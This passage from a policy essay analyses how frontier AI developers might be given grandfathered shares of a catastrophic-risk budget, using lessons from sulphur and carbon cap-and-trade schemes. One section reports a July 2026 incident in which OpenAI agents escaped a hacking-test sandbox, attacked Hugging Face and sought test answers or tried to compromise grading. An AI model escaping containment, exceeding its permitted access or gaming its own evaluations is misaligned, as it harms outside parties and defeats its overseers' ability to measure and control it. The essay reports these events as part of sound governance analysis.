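The programme still required cuts despite this because its cap was so far below past emissions. Suppose emissions start at 100 and the cap is 50. If cheap coal cuts emissions by 17, about a third of the required reduction, the cap still has to force the other 33. With a cap of 99, as in Europe, the same fall of 17 would have met the cap without any further cuts.

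### Saving allowances for later

American utilities could also bank unused allowances for later years. Early cuts were cheap and utilities knew that the limits would tighten in 2000, so many cut more than they had to and saved the difference. In 2004 power plants emitted 10.2 million tons of sulphur dioxide, although the yearly allocation was about 9.4 million, and saved allowances covered the gap. Emissions reached the long-term goal of 8.95 million tons in 2007. Banking brings cuts forward and lets some emissions happen later, without changing the total permitted over the whole period.

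Banking, however, carries the excess from an overly generous initial cap into later years. If cheap coal had cut a utility's emissions anyway, the utility could save an unused allowance and use it to emit a ton years later. The EPA had no authority to tighten the cap when it learned more.

Mistakes in measurement would matter more for risk shares than for emission allowances, because a utility that banks an allowance has kept a ton of sulphur dioxide out of the air, while a developer could bank risk that it had already imposed on everyone. Suppose Developer X has a share of 0.04% a year, and assessors put its actual risk at 0.02% a year for ten years. X banks the unused 0.2 percentage points and uses them all in year eleven, when it runs a risk of 0.24%. Its assessed total over the eleven years is 0.44%, which is what its shares allow. But if the assessors were wrong and X's real risk in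 the first ten years was 0.04% a year, its total is 0.64%.

### Why there is no meter for catastrophe

The European data problem was temporary because carbon dioxide emissions had always been measurable. Once the EU required verified reports, the allowance price adjusted within days and the Commission used the figures to tighten the next cap. By contrast, a bad estimate of catastrophic risk might never be discovered.

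A developer's record of avoiding catastrophe is little help in measuring its risk. If its risk of causing a catastrophe is p a year, its chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. After ten years without a catastrophe, an outsider using the usual 95% standard could rule out only a yearly risk above about 26%, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. Showing to the same standard that the risk is no higher than 0.04% a year would take about 7,500 years without a catastrophe, and the risk would have to stay constant throughout.

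To estimate a developer's past catastrophic risk, assessors would have to rely on tests of what its models can do, inspections of its safeguards and their own judgement. They might also count smaller accidents, but they would need to know how often a small accident turns into a large one. No outside body has verified a figure for any AI developer's past catastrophic risk, so a government that wanted to grandfather risk shares would have to construct the baseline after the fact.

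Assessors can't go back and measure what German factories emitted in 1990, but they can rerun an old AI model, if its developer still has it, and test it with better methods. This would show what the model could do, though not who had access to it at the time or how well the developer guarded it. Records of computing power would help divide a risk budget among developers, but they don't measure the total risk.

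The consequences of a wrong baseline are easy to work out. Suppose all developers together create 0.8 units of risk a year, but the figures they report for the baseline period add up to 1.0. The government orders a 10% cut and sets the budget at 0.9. Developers are already at 0.8, so nobody has to do anything, and they could increase their risk by an eighth without breaking the limit. The more the baseline overstates the true risk, the deeper the cut has to be before it has any effect:

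| Reported baseline compared with true risk | Cut needed before the cap has any effect |
|---|---|
| 5% too high | about 5% |
| 25% too high | 20% |
| Twice as high | 50% |
| Ten times as high | 90% |

The American cap was set at about half of past emissions, so it would still have required cuts even if the baseline had been nearly twice the true figure. A baseline for AI risk could quite possibly be off by a factor of ten.

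This failure happens only if the exaggeration later disappears. If assessors kept using the same inflated method, they would still measure 1.0, and developers would have to cut that figure to 0.9, which would mean a true risk of 0.72. In Europe the method changed. Companies had largely supplied the baseline themselves, but independent verifiers checked emissions from 2005 onwards. A new AI regulator would probably also improve its methods after the first allocation. If better tests then showed that models were less dangerous than assessors had thought, developers would gain spare shares without making anything safer. If the tests showed the opposite, the cap would become much stricter than the government had intended, and developers would press for a larger budget.

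### High estimates first, low ones afterwards

Under a plain threshold, such as a rule that no company may create more than 1% risk a month, a developer always gains from a low estimate, so an assessor knows to be suspicious of low figures. Under grandfathered shares, a developer gains from a high estimate in the baseline period, because that brings it a larger share, and from a low estimate in every later year, because that uses up less of the share. The assessor therefore has to be suspicious of high figures in the baseline period and low figures afterward.

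A developer that claimed its own models had been dangerous might lose customers, and lawyers could quote the claim in court. A steelmaker that reports high emissions risks much less. Developers might therefore exaggerate less than the incentive suggests. The claim would be less risky if it concerned a model the developer had already withdrawn.

Exaggeration can't loosen the cap if the government fixes the total first, as Congress did, and uses the baseline only to divide it. If the three developers, X, Y and Z, have real risks of 0.08%, 0.07% and 0.05% a year and share a fixed budget of 0.1%, honest reports give them 0.04%, 0.035% and 0.025%. If X reports 0.12% instead, its share rises to 0.05%, while Y's falls to 0.029% and Z's to 0.021%. X gains at its rivals' expense, so they have a reason to challenge its figures, as European companies did. But if all three exaggerate by half, their shares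 are the same as if all had been honest, so none has a reason to challenge the others.

Developers could also raise their real risk to gain a larger share. Grubb and Neuhoff warned in 2006 that using 2005 as the base year for the next European allocation would teach companies that emitting more now brings larger allocations later. An AI developer that expected next year to be part of the baseline might rush a model's release or delay an expensive safeguard. A baseline period that is already over, like the American one, removes that incentive. But outsiders probably tested developers' models least in the years before developers expected a risk budget.

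## What each measure of frontier activity would reward

To grandfather risk shares, a government would have to decide what counts as past frontier activity. It could use the computing power each developer spent on training, the capability of its models, its sales or users, or the catastrophic risk that assessors think it created. Each measure would reward something different, so a company's share would depend on which one the government chose.

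| Baseline | What it pays for | Who could check it | How a developer could inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large training runs, useful or not | Cloud companies and chip sellers | Repeat runs, or book other work as training |
| Model capability | Having a strong model on the chosen date | Testers who rerun the tests | Enter many versions and publish the best score |
| Sales or users | A large customer base | Accountants | Give access away, or bundle it with other products |
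| Assessed risk | Danger the developer has not removed | Evaluators with inside access | Leave safeguards off, or pick a gloomy assessor |

### Computing power

Computing power is the easiest of these to check. Gan cites research showing that regulators could detect and count it, and that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would base regulation on it, partly because only a few companies can do the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. But that proposal uses computing power to decide which companies need oversight. A compute baseline would also set how much danger each company may create, and computing power is a poor guide to that.

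Training compute isn't a reliable guide to how good a model is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 500 trillion trillion operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that OpenAI used 66 trillion trillion to train GPT-5, released a month later. It labels both estimates speculative. On its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests, Grok 4 scores 147 and GPT-5 scores 150. A baseline based on those two training runs would have given xAI 88% of the shares for a slightly weaker model. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek almost matched GPT-5's score with about a fiftieth of Grok 4's computing power, though it had nine more months of research to draw on than xAI did, so the comparison somewhat overstates its efficiency.

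A compute baseline rewards inputs, so a developer that repeats a failed run gets a larger share than one that succeeds the first time.

Regulators would also have to decide which computing power counts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from a vast amount of text, as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. Early regulations used the computing power needed for pre-training to decide which models to cover. Developers have since put more of their effort into later stages of training, so counting only pre-training would miss much of what they do. Counting all computing power would include work for customers. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. A company with such a pool could reclassify other work as training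 once training brought it a larger share. Any company that expected the current year to count would also have reason to train more before the year ended.

A compute baseline would also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, companies would be buying about six times as much each quarter two years after the baseline, but the shares would still follow the old pattern of ownership. The permit sales in Plan A would avoid this problem because they would not depend on companies' past activity. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* adds that selling permits before companies build the hardware makes the charge harder to evade.

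### Model capability

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. By Epoch AI's count, 17 models took first place between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

If a baseline favoured the leader, developers' shares would depend heavily on the date chosen. In Epoch AI's scores, Google had the strongest model on 1 December 2025, but OpenAI led on 15 December because it had released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. The stronger of OpenAI's two versions was ahead by about one point, which was within the margin of error of several points.

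The count of 17 overstates how often one company overtook another, because it includes changes between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 between them held the top from September 2024 to March 2025, and its o3-pro and GPT-5 did so from June to October 2025. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the top score, however small, as a change of leader, and says several leads would last somewhat longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. A regulator could smooth out the remaining changes by averaging over two or three years.

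Unlike amounts of fuel or carbon, scores on a capability index have no natural zero, so a regulator turning them into shares would have to choose where to start counting, and the tests give no basis for that choice. For example, five American models from the first half of 2026 had these scores: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro (161.3), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (161.0), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (155.1), Meta's Muse Spark (154.6) and xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta (148.9). If shares are proportional to the scores, the developers get nearly equal shares of between 19% and 21%. If the regulator counts only points above 150, OpenAI gets 35%, Anthropic 34%, Google 16%, Meta 14% and xAI nothing.

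Developers can also raise their scores without building a better model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best of many results inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good. If the results varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 would be about 20 points above the average. A regulator could have outsiders repeat the tests, but the paper also warns about evaluators who are paid by the companies they rate, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis.

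A capability baseline would also reverse the usual purpose of measuring capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* treats a dangerous capability as a trigger for more safety measures. Under a capability baseline, a test that found the same capability would earn the developer permission to create more risk. The baseline would also miss some dangers. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that some systems may be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on general tests.

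### Sales and users

If the burden of cutting back should count, as Knight argues, that favours a baseline of sales or users, because customer numbers are the closest measure of how many people would bear it. Under this baseline, a developer also couldn't enlarge its share by racing to build a stronger model, except through the customers the model attracted.

Accountants already audit revenue, so a regulator could check it easily, but a company with more users can have less revenue. Suppose one company has 500 million people on a free product and $10 billion in revenue, while a rival has 5 million business users and $15 billion in revenue. The first company would get 99% of the two companies' shares if the regulator counted users and 40% if it counted revenue. Companies could also raise their user counts by giving access away or building their models into products that people already use.

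The larger weakness of a sales baseline is that much of the danger may arise before a developer sells anything. In the accounts that Gan uses, paying customers make up at most about a quarter of spending on computing power, and a sales baseline would miss the rest. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that answering OpenAI's 2.5 billion prompts a day takes roughly 1,000 trillion trillion operations a year, and that training one of the most powerful models takes nearly as many. A company that spent a year training such a model and sold nothing would use about as much computing power as all of OpenAI's customers, but would get no share.

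### Assessed risk, and three developers with a newcomer

Assessed risk would be the worst choice if the government applied it without adjustment, even though it measures what the government wants to limit and is the closest equivalent of past emissions. An invented example shows why.

Suppose Developer A used 50% of the computing power in the baseline period, B used 30% and C used 20%, while D did not yet exist. Assessors put the total catastrophic risk at 0.2% a year, of which A created 20%, B 60% and C 20%. The government sets a budget of 0.1% a year. The last three columns give each developer's share of that budget.

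| Developer | Compute used | Risk created per year | By assessed risk | By compute | By compute × common safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.04% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 0.12% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 0.04% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If shares are based on assessed risk, B gets the largest, although it is the least careful developer. It creates five times as much risk as A for each unit of computing power, and twice as much as C. All three would have to halve their risk, but B might find this easiest, since it has neglected safeguards that the others already pay for. If B could reach 0.03% at little cost, it could sell half its share.

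Under the compute baseline, B gets 30% of the budget, or 0.03% a year, and has to cut its risk by three quarters. A gets 0.05%, which is more than the 0.04% it creates, so it could sell the difference or take more risk. That seems fair while A is careful. But if A were as careless as B, it would create 0.2% a year on its own and still get half the budget, because its share depends on compute, not safeguards.

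A common safety rate would give the same shares as compute alone. The equivalent of the sulphur programme's standard emission rate would be 0.01% of risk for every tenth of the total computing power, so A would get 0.05%, B 0.03% and C 0.02%. If the rate were 50% higher, the shares would add up to 0.15%, and the government would scale them back to the same figures to fit the budget. Under the Phase II rule, which used a plant's own rate when that was lower than the standard, A would get only 0.04%, exactly the risk it creates, and would have nothing to sell.

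D gets nothing in any column, even if it would be the safest of the four.

An assessor who exaggerated every developer's risk by the same factor would leave the shares unchanged, but opinions about catastrophe vary so much that the shares could depend on who assessed each developer. Gan notes that surveys give median probabilities of 5 to 10%, that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25% for an AI takeover by 2100, and that his own baseline is 75%. These figures cover different events and periods, but that explains only part of the gap. If a pessimist assessed A and tripled its estimate to 0.12%, while the other two developers' estimates stayed the same, A's share of the budget would rise from 20% to 43%.

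A risk baseline could even pay developers for keeping testers out. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes counting the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, with each tester's hours weighted as

counted hours = hours × independence × access.

The access weight runs from 1.0 for a tester who can examine the inside of the model to 0.2 for one who can only use it from outside. The paper calls these weights placeholders. With fully independent testers, 1,000 hours of full access count as 1,000, while 3,000 hours from outside count as 600. The fewer weighted hours a model has, the larger the safety buffer its developer must hold, because it is less certain what the model might do. A careful assessor would likewise give a little-tested model a higher risk estimate, which would bring its developer a larger share under a risk baseline.

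### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from the closed environment where they were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, according to Holland & Knight. Early coverage in Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, while Holland & Knight describes an attempt to compromise the grading system. On either account, the agents were interfering with the kind of test that a capability baseline would depend on.

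Only a risk baseline would change OpenAI's share in response to the breach, probably by increasing it. OpenAI attributed the breach mainly to an internal research model "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its released models, and said the models involved were running with reduced safeguards. A compute baseline would treat the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol alike. A sales baseline would exclude the research model because no customer could buy it, and an index of published models would exclude it too.

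Suppose developer A in the table had a breach like this in the baseline year because it had switched off some safeguards, and assessors raised their estimate of its risk from 0.04% to 0.10%. The total would become 0.26%, and A's share of the budget would rise from 20% to 38%, while B's would fall to 46% and C's to 15%. If A then switched its safeguards back on and returned to 0.04%, it would have to cut its risk by only about 4% to stay within its free share. C, which creates the same 0.04% and had no breach, would have to cut its risk by 62%.

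No assessor has published figures for OpenAI from before and after the breach, so the size of the jump is invented. The real jump might be smaller, because an assessor who already expected failures like this would have less reason to revise the estimate. But any increase would enlarge the company's share, and the company would gain most from a fault it could fix cheaply. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Acting on those signs would have lowered the company's measured risk and, under this baseline, its share.

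### What defenders of grandfathering can repair

Few defenders of grandfathering would accept a raw risk baseline, and they have good answers to many of the objections to it. Using a period that has already ended would stop developers from gaining by new accidents. If Congress chose 2025, the breach of July 2026 would neither raise nor lower OpenAI's share. But a developer that took dangerous shortcuts in 2025 would keep the benefit for as long as the shares lasted. Companies could also work out which past date suits them best. Under a capability baseline that favoured the leader, Google would lobby for 1 December 2025 and OpenAI for 15 December.

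A standard rate would do more, because it removes the reward for carelessness whatever the date. In the example, it cuts B's share of the budget from 60% to 30%. The drawback is that the government would have to go back to counting computing power, or some other measure of size, with the problems of defining it.

The government could also deduct part of a developer's share after a verified incident, which comes close to Bovens's condition that a claim from past use depends on good stewardship. Under a risk baseline, the deduction would have to be large to penalize the developer. In the example, the breach raised A's share from 0.02% to 0.038%, so the government would have to take away 48% of the new share just to cancel the gain. Under a compute baseline, the breach adds nothing to the share, so any deduction would leave A worse off.

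Deductions also give companies a reason to keep quiet about incidents. Hugging Face caught the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own technical report is also the source of the missed warning signs that Axios describes. If being this open had reduced OpenAI's share, its lawyers might have advised it to disclose less. A regulator could make the deduction smaller for a company that comes forward. With a 10% deduction for a reported incident and 40% for a concealed one, a company would do better by reporting only if it thinks its chance of being caught is above 25%.

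Evaluators inside the company would raise that chance. In Holland & Knight's summary of Amodei's plan, they would work there much as US bank supervisors work inside the largest banks, and would report incidents as they happened. That would help with incidents that someone notices, but it would help less with a developer that runs large risks and has so far been lucky, because there would be no incident to report.

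With a past date, a standard rate and deductions, B would gain nothing from its carelessness, and A would lose part of its share after an accident. But A would still start with half the budget because it was the largest developer in the baseline period. If A lost 10% of its share for a breach, and the government divided that between B and C in proportion to their size, A would have 45% of the budget, B 33% and C 22%. A would have to lose more than 40% of its share before C, with a clean record, caught up.

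## Whether the first division of shares decides who stays ahead

Developer A's half of the budget would matter less if C could buy shares from it. If the independence property held for AI, grandfathering would make today's leaders richer without deciding who builds the best models in later years. If the property failed, a formula based on past activity could keep the companies in their present order.

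### Why the starting shares might not matter

The starting shares might not matter because using a free allowance costs its owner the sale price, as it did for the European power companies. In symbols, a firm that receives A allowances and emits e tonnes makes

profit = g(e) + P × (A − e),

where P is the allowance price and g(e) is what the firm earns before counting allowances. The firm gains by emitting more until the next tonne adds only P to g(e). The size of A has no effect on where that happens. It adds a fixed sum, P × A, which the firm gets whatever it does.

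The same reasoning applies to risk shares. Suppose C could earn $150 million with a share of 0.01% a year and A could earn $100 million with it. If A owns the share, both gain from a sale at, say, $120 million. If C owns it, C keeps it. C builds the model in both cases, and the first division affects only whether C pays A for the share.

Hahn and Stavins (2012), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, explain why this appeals to governments, which can fix the cap and let the legislature hand out allowances to win support without changing pollution or its total cost to society. Zaklan (2016) adds that if a plant's free allowances do affect its emissions, the scheme is not cutting pollution as cheaply as it could.

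The argument holds only under several conditions. The market has to be competitive, so that nobody can move the price or gain by refusing to sell. Trades have to be cheap, and firms have to be confident that the regulator will accept them. A firm's allocation must not depend on what it does later. And a firm without allowances needs the cash or credit to buy them.

Small departures from these conditions should have small effects. Suppose an allowance sells for $20 and each side of a trade pays a broker $1. Buying one then costs $21, and selling one brings in $19. A plant that could remove a tonne for $20 would do so if it otherwise had to buy an allowance, but not if it already held one. Free allowances would therefore raise that plant's emissions slightly, and other plants would have to cut theirs by the same amount.

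### Two tests of the theory

The effect of initial allowances on later emissions is hard to test because grandfathered allowances are based on past emissions, and plants that polluted heavily in the past usually still do. A simple comparison will therefore find that plants with more allowances emit more, even if the allowances have no effect.

Fowlie and Perloff (2008), in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs*, got around this by using a feature of the Los Angeles market for nitrogen oxides, a cause of smog. The market opened in 1994 with 392 facilities, and the regulator gave each one a schedule of free permits that shrank every year. To keep facilities from all trading at once, it randomly assigned each to one of two groups, cutting one group's permits each January and the other's each July. In the first half of every year, a facility in the July group therefore had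 about 13% more permits than it would have had in the January group, for reasons unrelated to its business.

In a simple comparison, facilities with 10% more permits emitted 4 to 5% more. When Fowlie and Perloff used only the randomly assigned differences in permits, they found no significant link between permits and emissions. In their most reliable calculations, the simple estimate was too high to be consistent with the random-assignment results at the 95% confidence level. J-PAL's *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States*, which summarizes the 2013 journal version, calls this support but not proof that permit allocations don't affect emissions, because the estimates were too imprecise to rule out every sizeable effect.

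The result is persuasive because the Los Angeles market was far from ideal. Early on, brokers charged $150 a trade plus 3.5% of its value. Customers repeatedly sued one of the main brokers for failing to deliver permits they had paid for, and the regulator amended the rules 17 times in about a dozen years. American judges had expected such problems to matter. In July 2008 a federal appeals court ruled against what would have been the country's largest emissions market, and remarked that small transaction costs were "hardly likely".

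The Los Angeles test is weaker evidence about AI, though. The random differences in allocation were modest and lasted six months at a time, and every firm knew they would not change its total over the life of the programme. The test is therefore of little help in predicting what would happen in a market where one firm starts with half the permits and another with none.

Spain provided another test. Reguant and Ellerman (2008), in *Grandfathering and the endowment effect*, studied 36 coal-burning units at 19 plants in the first phase of the EU scheme. The government divided the coal allowances in proportion to

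x ÷ y²,

where x is a unit's past emissions and y is the carbon dioxide it emits per megawatt-hour, and it guaranteed each unit at least 55% of its past emissions. Take two units with the same past emissions, one emitting 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour and the other 1.1. The cleaner unit got 49% more allowances.

A carbon price also encourages cleaner units to run more, so Reguant and Ellerman had to separate that effect from any effect of the free allowances. A unit's allocation depended on the square of y, and they assumed that its carbon cost rose linearly with y. If owners took the allocation itself into account, the units that the squared term favoured should have run more often than their costs justified. Daily output from 2002 to 2006 showed no systematic sign of this. Reguant and Ellerman acknowledge that the linear assumption is strong. Spain also subsidised domestic coal, which covered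 about half of an average unit's production, but they controlled for the subsidy.

Neither study found that owners ran their plants differently because of free allowances they had already received. But their results don't cover allowances that an owner has yet to earn.

### How Europe paid old plants to stay open

In most American schemes, the regulator divided the allowances once, and everyone understood that it would not do so again. European governments divided them separately for each phase, and owners expected their actions in one phase to affect their allowances in the next. Neuhoff, Keats Martínez and Sato (2006), in *Allocation, Incentives and Distortions*, analysed how that expectation affected power companies' decisions.

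Suppose an allowance costs €20, and a company expects each tonne it emits now to bring it half an allowance in the next phase. Emitting a tonne then costs it only €10, so it won't make a cut that costs €15. If many companies do the same, the price has to rise above €20 to keep emissions under the cap. When only one country updates its baseline, its companies cut less and companies elsewhere have to cut more, so the EU meets the same cap at a higher total cost.

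Several governments promised not to base later allocations on more recent emissions. Neuhoff and colleagues doubted they could keep this promise, since it is hard to picture a government in 2011 giving free allowances to a plant that closed in 2003. In May 2006 the European Commission announced that it would use 2005 emissions to judge the next round of national plans.

Most countries also had an explicit closure rule. In Germany, a plant that emitted less than a tenth of its baseline got no allowances from the following year. Neuhoff and colleagues assumed that a coal plant started with 2,840 free allowances a year for each megawatt of capacity. At €20 each, a 500-megawatt plant's allowances would be worth €28.4 million a year. The owner would keep the plant open if doing so cost less than that, even if a new plant could produce the same electricity more cheaply.

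Neuhoff and colleagues simulated the British power system with carbon at €20 a tonne. When companies bought their allowances or received a one-time free allocation, they closed 7.1 gigawatts of old plant by 2015 and 14.2 by 2022. When companies lost free allowances for closing a plant, they closed only 2.5 gigawatts by 2015 and 7.2 by 2022. Keeping the old plants open made electricity a little cheaper for a time but delayed investment in cleaner plants. Emissions were only slightly higher, averaging 187 million tonnes a year instead of 178 million. These are forecasts from a model, and Neuhoff and colleagues warn that modest changes to the assumptions can reverse the results.

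### New plants and new companies

Every EU government also reserved free allowances for new plants. There are good arguments for such a new-entrant reserve, since giving allowances only to old plants looks unfair, and free allowances help a new company borrow and challenge the large utilities. But Neuhoff and colleagues point out that existing utilities started most of the new projects, so "new entrant" was a slightly misleading name.

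The details of the reserve could affect what companies would build. The Netherlands used one rate for every fuel, based on an efficient gas plant. France, Germany and Poland gave the most allowances per kilowatt to new plants with high emissions, such as coal plants. Under the central assumptions of the British simulation, the choice between these designs made no difference, because both led companies to build gas plants sooner, and emissions in England and Wales fell by about 8 million tonnes. When Neuhoff and colleagues assumed that gas would be expensive and that the free allowances would not shrink over time, new coal became the better investment. Emissions were then 43 million tonnes higher than with auctioning, which is more than the 20 million tonne difference between auctioning and no carbon price. Part of the increase must come from the high gas price itself. And since the whole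 EU is under one cap, more coal in practice would mostly push up the price of allowances.

The Acid Rain Program avoided these distortions because its allocation was permanent. An owner who closed an old plant kept the allowances and could sell them, so the owner had no reason to run the plant just to keep them. An entirely new plant generally had to buy allowances from existing owners or at the small yearly auction. The Los Angeles market had a similar rule, but it kept a reserve for clean new companies that created jobs.

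A permanent allocation is efficient in one sense, because old and new plants pay the same price for an extra ton, but it also makes newcomers pay former polluters for years. Burtraw and McCormack (2017) add that firms that are new to a market, or get no free allowances, may worry that they won't find any to buy. That worry might keep a company from building at all, even if in theory it could buy whatever it needs.

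### Exempting what already exists

American law has also protected old plants more directly by exempting them from standards that new ones must meet, such as the 1971 sulphur limit for coal plants. In 1977 Congress added new source review, under which a company needs a permit, and usually modern pollution controls, to build a large plant or make a major change to an old one. An owner can avoid the cost by keeping an old plant running without major changes.

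An exemption is a stronger advantage than a free allowance, because an exempt plant can emit an extra tonne without giving up an allowance it could have sold. Plants that didn't meet the 1971 standard still produced most of the sulphur dioxide from American power plants in 1985. This doesn't show how many of them the exemption kept open, since coal plants can run for decades and many would have been operating anyway.

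If an AI law required safety tests only for new models, a developer could avoid them by adding capabilities to an old model, much as a utility might avoid new source review by patching up an old boiler. Risk shares that covered every model a developer runs would not have this problem.

### Would a leader sell to its rival?

Risk shares could fail most of the conditions for independence. A government might ban trading, because a share is permission to endanger the public and lawmakers may not want a company to sell it to one they trust less. The first division would then be final. D, the newcomer in the earlier example, would have no share and no legal way to get one, however safe or capable it was.

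Even if the government allowed trading, the leaders might refuse to sell. In the example above, C could earn $150 million with a share that is worth $100 million to A. If C's new model would also take $70 million of profit from A, A would want at least $170 million for the share, which is more than C could pay. Unless B sold instead, C would not build the model. B might sell if it expected to lose less than A, though it would have to consider whether C's next model would compete with its own. If thirty developers held shares and C's success cost each of them only $2 million, C would easily find a seller.

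European carbon allowances don't have this problem. Thousands of plants hold them, and a Spanish coal plant can buy from a Polish cement works that doesn't compete with it. The Los Angeles permit market was much smaller. Fowlie and Perloff cite strong evidence, from Kolstad and Wolak, that some electricity generators bought permits in 2000 and 2001 partly to raise the price of power in California. The regulator removed the generators from the market in 2001. A market of three to five frontier AI developers would be smaller still, and all of them would be direct competitors. Each might independently refuse to sell to a newcomer, and any agreement among them to refuse would support the charge that pacing creates a cartel.

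Replacing free shares with an auction might not solve this. In a theoretical model by André, a leader has market power when firms trade permits after the first allocation. The auction gives the leader too few permits and in most cases leads to higher total costs than grandfathering, unless it also weakens the leader's power in later trading. André is concerned with the cost of cutting pollution, though. Someone who mainly wants to stop today's leaders from staying ahead might not mind if the leader got too small a share.

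A larger version of the American auction might work better. If the government held back a fifth of everyone's shares each year and sold them, newcomers could bid for a risk of 0.02% a year out of a budget of 0.1%. C received the same amount for all its past activity when shares followed computing power. The leaders could bid too, so the government might have to limit how much each could buy.

Paying for shares could be harder for a newcomer than for an established company, because lenders may not believe a new AI company's forecasts. In textbook models, any company that can use a share profitably can borrow the money to buy it. The newcomer's rivals would also have their windfall from the free shares to spend on computing power and staff. The first division would then affect research as well as wealth, because richer companies could afford experiments that poorer ones couldn't.

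A temporary disadvantage might also last longer in AI, because a developer that has to wait six months to train its next model has to wait to use that model to help build the one after it. By contrast, a factory in Los Angeles that had fewer permits from January to June was back on equal terms in July.

### Whether a departing developer keeps its share

Any AI regulator would also have to decide whether to update the shares. The order of companies at the frontier has changed often since 2023, so a division based on one past period would soon look arbitrary. A government in 2030 seems very unlikely to let a company that no longer builds frontier models keep a fifth of the national risk budget. But if developers expected an update, they would have the usual incentive to inflate their activity to gain a larger share.

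A closure rule for AI would probably have the same effect as the German one. Suppose C falls far behind and wants to leave the frontier. Its shares are worth $80 million a year, but it loses them if its frontier work drops below a tenth of the baseline level. If that minimum costs $30 million a year, C will keep training models that few people want, sell the shares it doesn't need and still make money. If the shares were permanent, C could close its frontier work and sell them all. Both rules would allow the same total risk, but under the closure rule some of it would go to work done only to keep the shares.

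Permanent shares would be hard to defend politically, because a company that had left the frontier would go on charging newcomers to enter it. An expiry date would be a compromise. If shares lasted, say, five years whether or not the company used them, C would have no reason to pretend to be active, and newcomers would know when the old division would end. But if developers began to expect another free division when the five years ended, they would again have a reason to increase their activity before it.

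### How followers have caught up so far

These problems matter less if a developer can catch up without a large share. In AI, followers have often stayed close to the leaders with far fewer resources, and the best-studied examples are Chinese. In December 2026 the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers were about six to seven months behind the American frontier, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American companies.

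The estimates draw on work by Epoch AI and by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Epoch AI found an average gap of about seven months between public releases, though ChinaTalk would add two months because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. The Institute for Progress started from computing power. The top American developers have about 16 times as much as the top Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimated that Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the evidence for the distillation estimate is thin.

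According to ChinaTalk, followers also gain in other ways. Specialised training data often costs much less a few months after the leaders first buy it. Followers can copy methods that the leaders have already shown to work, and some steal secrets. ChinaTalk compares these advantages to a cyclist saving energy by riding close behind another.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much unequal shares might matter. Going from equal computing power to 16 times as much takes four doublings, so a 13-month lead works out at about three and a quarter months for each doubling. Suppose shares limited computing power and the same pattern held inside one country:

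| Developer | A's computing power compared with its own | Months behind A without copying | Months behind if copying recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.7 times | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| C | 2.5 times | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Newcomer with a tenth of A's | 10 times | 10.8 | 5.4 |

On this arithmetic, a very unequal division leads to gaps of months, not years. That is reassuring about lock-in, but the estimate relies on a trend from a period when nobody limited the leaders, and it assumes that A's lead doesn't help it pull further ahead. The reassurance also doesn't extend to a developer with no share.

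Learning from the leaders would help a follower much more if shares limited computing power than if they limited assessed risk, because it reduces the computing power a follower needs. A model that matches A's best model probably has many of the same dangerous capabilities, however little computing power its developer used to train it, so its developer would need a similar share under a risk limit. A government could therefore leave followers more room by measuring computing power, but it would then miss some of the risk they create.

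The effect on the lead also depends on the kind of limit. ChinaTalk expects that restricting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying releases may hardly change the gap. If learning from American models saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies hold each new model back for six months longer, Chinese developers would be learning from models roughly six months older. Risk shares that a developer had to use only when it released a model might have a similar effect, by encouraging the leaders to keep their best models to themselves.

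The leaders are also making their models harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, and OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. ChinaTalk thinks this could be very important but notes that Anthropic itself expects people to find ways around it. Programming ability is especially hard to protect because customers can see each action a model takes when it writes software for them, and followers can test whether the resulting code works.

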